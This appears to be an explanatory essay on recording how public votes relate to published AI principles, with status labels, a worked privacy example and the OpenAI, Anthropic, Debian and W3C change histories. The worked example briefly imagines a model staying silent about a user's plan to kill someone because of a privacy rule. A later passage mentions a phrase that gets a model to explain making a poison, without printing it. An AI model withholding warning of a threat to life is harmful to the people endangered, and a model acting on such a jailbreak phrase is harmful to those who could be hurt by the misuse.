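A developer can show that it hasn't altered a text since the vote by publishing a cryptographic hash of the text before voting starts. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a text. Adding a single comma to the text gives a completely different hash, so anyone with the archived text can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. A hash published after the vote proves much less, because the developer could have changed the text before computing it.

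The developer should store each person's votes together, under a code number instead of a name. Unlike vote totals, these records show how many of the people who voted on both halves of a merged principle approved both. But someone's age, town and opinions on a dozen political questions may be enough to identify them, even without a name. The developer could publish the votes without personal details and have an independent organization keep those details.

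Each vote should be recorded with the wording the person saw. The General Social Survey stores answers to each wording in a separate variable, with answers about "welfare" in natfare and answers about "assistance to the poor" in natfarey. When it introduced the alternative wordings in 1984, it kept the old ones in use, so researchers can still follow each series over time.

Combining the two variables would produce misleading numbers. The 2014 figures were 19 percent for "welfare" and 62 percent for "assistance to the poor." If half the sample received each wording, the combined figure would be 40.5 percent, which doesn't describe the answers to either question. If two-thirds received the "poor" wording, the combined figure would be about 48 percent, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

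A merged principle needs a link to each of its source statements, and each part of a split principle needs a link to the original. A rule that a developer infers from rankings has no votes to link to, so its record should list the prompts, answers and comments that led to it.

### Status labels and a worked example

Four labels cover most cases. "Approved as worded" means people voted on this exact text and it passed. "Tested as equivalent" means the text replaced an approved one and met all three conditions for carry-over. "Derived without a vote" applies to any other text the developer wrote, merged or inferred. "Superseded" means the developer has replaced or retired the text.

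A superseded text should also keep its earlier label, because people still approved it even though the developer no longer uses it. The labels don't cover a rule that voters rejected and the developer kept anyway. Calling that rule "derived without a vote" would be false, so the developer should mark it as rejected and show the vote result.

Here is how the labels would work for an imaginary principle about privacy.

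| Version | Text | Status when adopted | Approvals attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI should keep what users tell it private" | Approved as worded | 820 of 1,000 in the original vote |
| 2 | "AI should keep what users tell it confidential" | Tested as equivalent | 880 of 1,100 in a split ballot |
| 3 | "AI should keep what users tell it confidential unless a life is at risk" | Derived without a vote | None |

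The developer changes "private" to "confidential" to match its privacy policy. Outside readers see no change in what the principle requires, and the model's behavior doesn't change materially. In a split ballot, 891 of 1,100 people (81 percent) approve version 1 and 880 of 1,100 (80 percent) approve version 2. The 90 percent confidence interval for the change in approval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8, within the five-point margin the developer chose in advance.

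The 820 original approvals stay with version 1, along with the 891 it received in the split ballot. The record for version 2 links to these approvals as evidence but doesn't count them as votes for the new text. In the other half of the ballot, 880 people approved version 2 directly, so the developer could label it "approved as worded", but only if it had announced beforehand that the ballot would also count as a vote. Otherwise the developer could wait for the result and then pick whichever description looked better.

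Later, a user tells the model about a plan to kill someone, and the model keeps quiet because of the privacy rule. The developer adds the exception at once. Version 3 starts with no approvals, even though most of its words come from version 2. Some supporters of version 2 would welcome the exception and others would think it defeats the purpose of the rule, but we can't tell from the existing votes how many would take each view.

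If 760 of 1,000 people then approve version 3 in a full vote, its label changes to "approved as worded" and their votes count as approvals of that version. Until then, the developer can say only that people approved an earlier version without the exception. If voters reject version 3, the developer can go back to version 2, whose evidence is still on file.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic publish changes

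OpenAI dates each release of the Model Spec and puts the date in the document's web address. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to the October 29, 2026 version at its dated address. The company also keeps the source text and a change log on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it would no longer publish a blog post for every update, so anyone following all the changes must consult the document itself.

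OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize several updates. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI clarified its guidance on false premises and its principles on relationships between teenagers and the model, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and removed advice meant for older models. The notes also mention "a few other small changes and copy edits" without listing them. The October and December 2025 updates also combined new sections with minor edits. To find out whether one of the small changes affected a particular rule, a reader has to compare the texts.

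The October 2026 release is harder to trace because OpenAI reorganized the whole document around five values, including honesty and care. According to the change log, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules (Cornelißen 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It also adjusted some default behaviors and explained existing principles more clearly (Newsroom America 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). The document now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). This change looks editorial, but only a test would show whether it affects how a model interprets the rules.

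For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a separate document made comparing the old and new texts. Mowshowitz found many passages that OpenAI had moved or reworded, often piecemeal, and concentrated on what looked new and important. A reader with a full comparison still has to decide which changes matter. Comparison software often shows a moved passage as one deletion and one addition, which makes an unchanged rule look new. If each rule had a permanent number, readers could follow it to its new place.

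A release date also doesn't show when models began to follow that version. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the text. Someone who gets a strange answer in November can't assume the model had learned the rules released in October. The record therefore has to list which models the developer trained on which version.

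Anthropic's constitution has a less detailed public history. Anthropic dated the first edition of the current document January 21, 2026, and named its lead authors. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website, but not a change log or an archive of old versions. The constitution covers only general-access models, and Anthropic has some specialized models that don't fully fit it, so a record of approval would have to specify which models a text applies to.

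By late November 2026, the preface on Anthropic's website was nearly identical to the January edition. One difference is that the website has "all of our other guidance" where the January document has "all our other guidance". This doesn't affect the meaning, and the two versions may have differed from the start. But the opening of the web page has no version date or revision note, so a reader can't tell from it when the difference arose. Anthropic released the text for anyone to use freely, as OpenAI did with the Model Spec, so outsiders can legally keep their own archives.

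Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published account of its changes links individual sentences to public votes. In its September 2025 notes, OpenAI credits a collective alignment process with "several other improvements", and in its February 2025 announcement it says that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes, without specifying which. Participants in the 2025 study never voted on the resulting rules. Anthropic mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote. Readers have to compare the documents and guess whether a sentence from the 2023 vote survives in Claude's constitution.

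A replaced document may still influence later models. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution and discussions of it will spread through the text used to train future models, and that developers have no clean way to filter it out. Labeling a version "superseded" can therefore mean only that the developer no longer deliberately uses it.

### Who decides that a change is editorial

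An editorial change is supposed to preserve a text's meaning and effects, but people can honestly disagree about whether it does. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers build, had this problem. Its Social Contract, a list of promises to users, had since 1997 included a promise to keep the distribution "entirely free software". In April 2004, Debian's developers approved a resolution titled "Editorial Amendments To The Social Contract". The new text promised that "the Debian system and all its components" would be free.

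Anthony Towns, who managed Debian's releases, had read "software" in the old text as meaning programs, which allowed Debian to include manuals under restrictive licenses, as well as firmware, the code that runs inside devices such as network cards. Towns concluded that the new text no longer allowed this, which would have delayed an already late release. Other developers replied that "software" had always meant everything Debian distributed, so they considered the amendment editorial.

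Later that year, Debian's developers voted to suspend the amendments until after the release, which came out in June 2005. They voted on further exceptions for firmware in 2006 and 2008.

The developers had the full text in the first vote, and changes to the Social Contract needed a three-to-one majority. By the labels above, they approved the new version as worded. But the word "editorial" in the title gave busy voters a reason not to read closely, and some developers complained that the title had misled them. A ballot's title is part of what voters see, so it belongs in the record. An AI developer who asks the public about a principle should keep words like "editorial" and "clarification" off the ballot.

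The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains web standards such as CSS, has more precise rules. Its Process Document sorts changes into five classes:

1. Fixes to links or formatting that leave the text alone.
2. Changes to the text that don't affect what software must do to follow the standard, such as correcting a typo.
3. Changes that may affect what software must do but add no features.
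4. New features.
5. Changes to registries, which are tables of agreed values.

W3C treats class 1 and 2 changes as editorial and class 3 and 4 changes as substantive. A working group can publish editorial changes to a finished standard without a technical review, as long as no member votes against publication. Substantive changes need wider review, including by W3C's member organizations.

W3C's rules don't count resolving an ambiguity as an editorial change, because it changes what some software makers have to do. This is stricter than OpenAI's approach, which distinguishes clarifications from changes of principle. Towns's case supports the stricter rule, because the new text removed an ambiguity he had relied on. W3C also excludes a change from class 2 if there is any doubt or dissent about whether it alters the requirements.

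A developer could adopt the rule about dissent by letting any member of the outside panel block the label "editorial" when the panel assigns changes to the three tiers of approval. Giving every member of the public the same power would let one determined person force a vote on even punctuation changes. Working groups are small enough that their members usually know each other and have to keep working together, which discourages pointless objections.

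At OpenAI, anyone on staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. This probably catches many mistakes, but none of those people are independent of the company. In a September 2025 update, OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority from "Platform" to "Root" and placed it above the "System" level, which had previously ranked equally with it. The renaming alone would have been editorial, but the new ranking changed which instruction takes precedence in a conflict. OpenAI disclosed both changes, but a record that listed only the renaming would have hidden the more important change in ranking.

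### Whether records slow down corrections

The main objection to detailed records is that they make mistakes harder to fix. People who have to justify every edit in writing may put off small improvements, and a model may keep giving bad answers in the meantime. Outside readers can find errors quickly. Mowshowitz quotes one who reported a "critical error" in Claude's constitution on a first reading. A company should be able to correct a real error the same day.

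Version-control software automatically saves much of the record, including the old text, the new text, the date and the person who submitted the change. If the developer uploads only finished versions, the record won't show the individual edits behind each one. Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, so a sentence may have no single author. In that case, the developer can record who approved it.

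Writing the reasons takes more effort, and people may fill the space with phrases like "improves clarity". A better form would ask the editor for one example of an AI answer that the old text allowed and the new text forbids, or the reverse. An editor who believes no such example exists would write that down, which takes a few seconds for a typo, and outsiders could then try to find one.

Some reasons for changing a rule are unsafe to publish. If a developer rewrites a rule because a certain phrase gets the model to explain how to make a poison, printing the phrase would help people misuse the model. The developer could give the full reason to the outside panel immediately and publish it once the phrase no longer works.

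Keeping accurate records doesn't have to delay urgent changes, as long as the developer labels those changes honestly. W3C lets a working group add proposed corrections to a finished standard if it marks them as candidates that W3C has not yet approved. The official text stays in force until the correction passes review. An emergency fix to an AI principle has to take effect sooner, so the developer should mark the new wording "derived without a vote" and add a date for the vote.

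This label is easy to abuse, because a developer could call every change urgent and never hold the votes. The label should therefore appear beside the principle, with a link to the last approved wording. If the date passes without a vote, the label stays, and the developer can't count that principle when it reports how many of its rules the public has approved.
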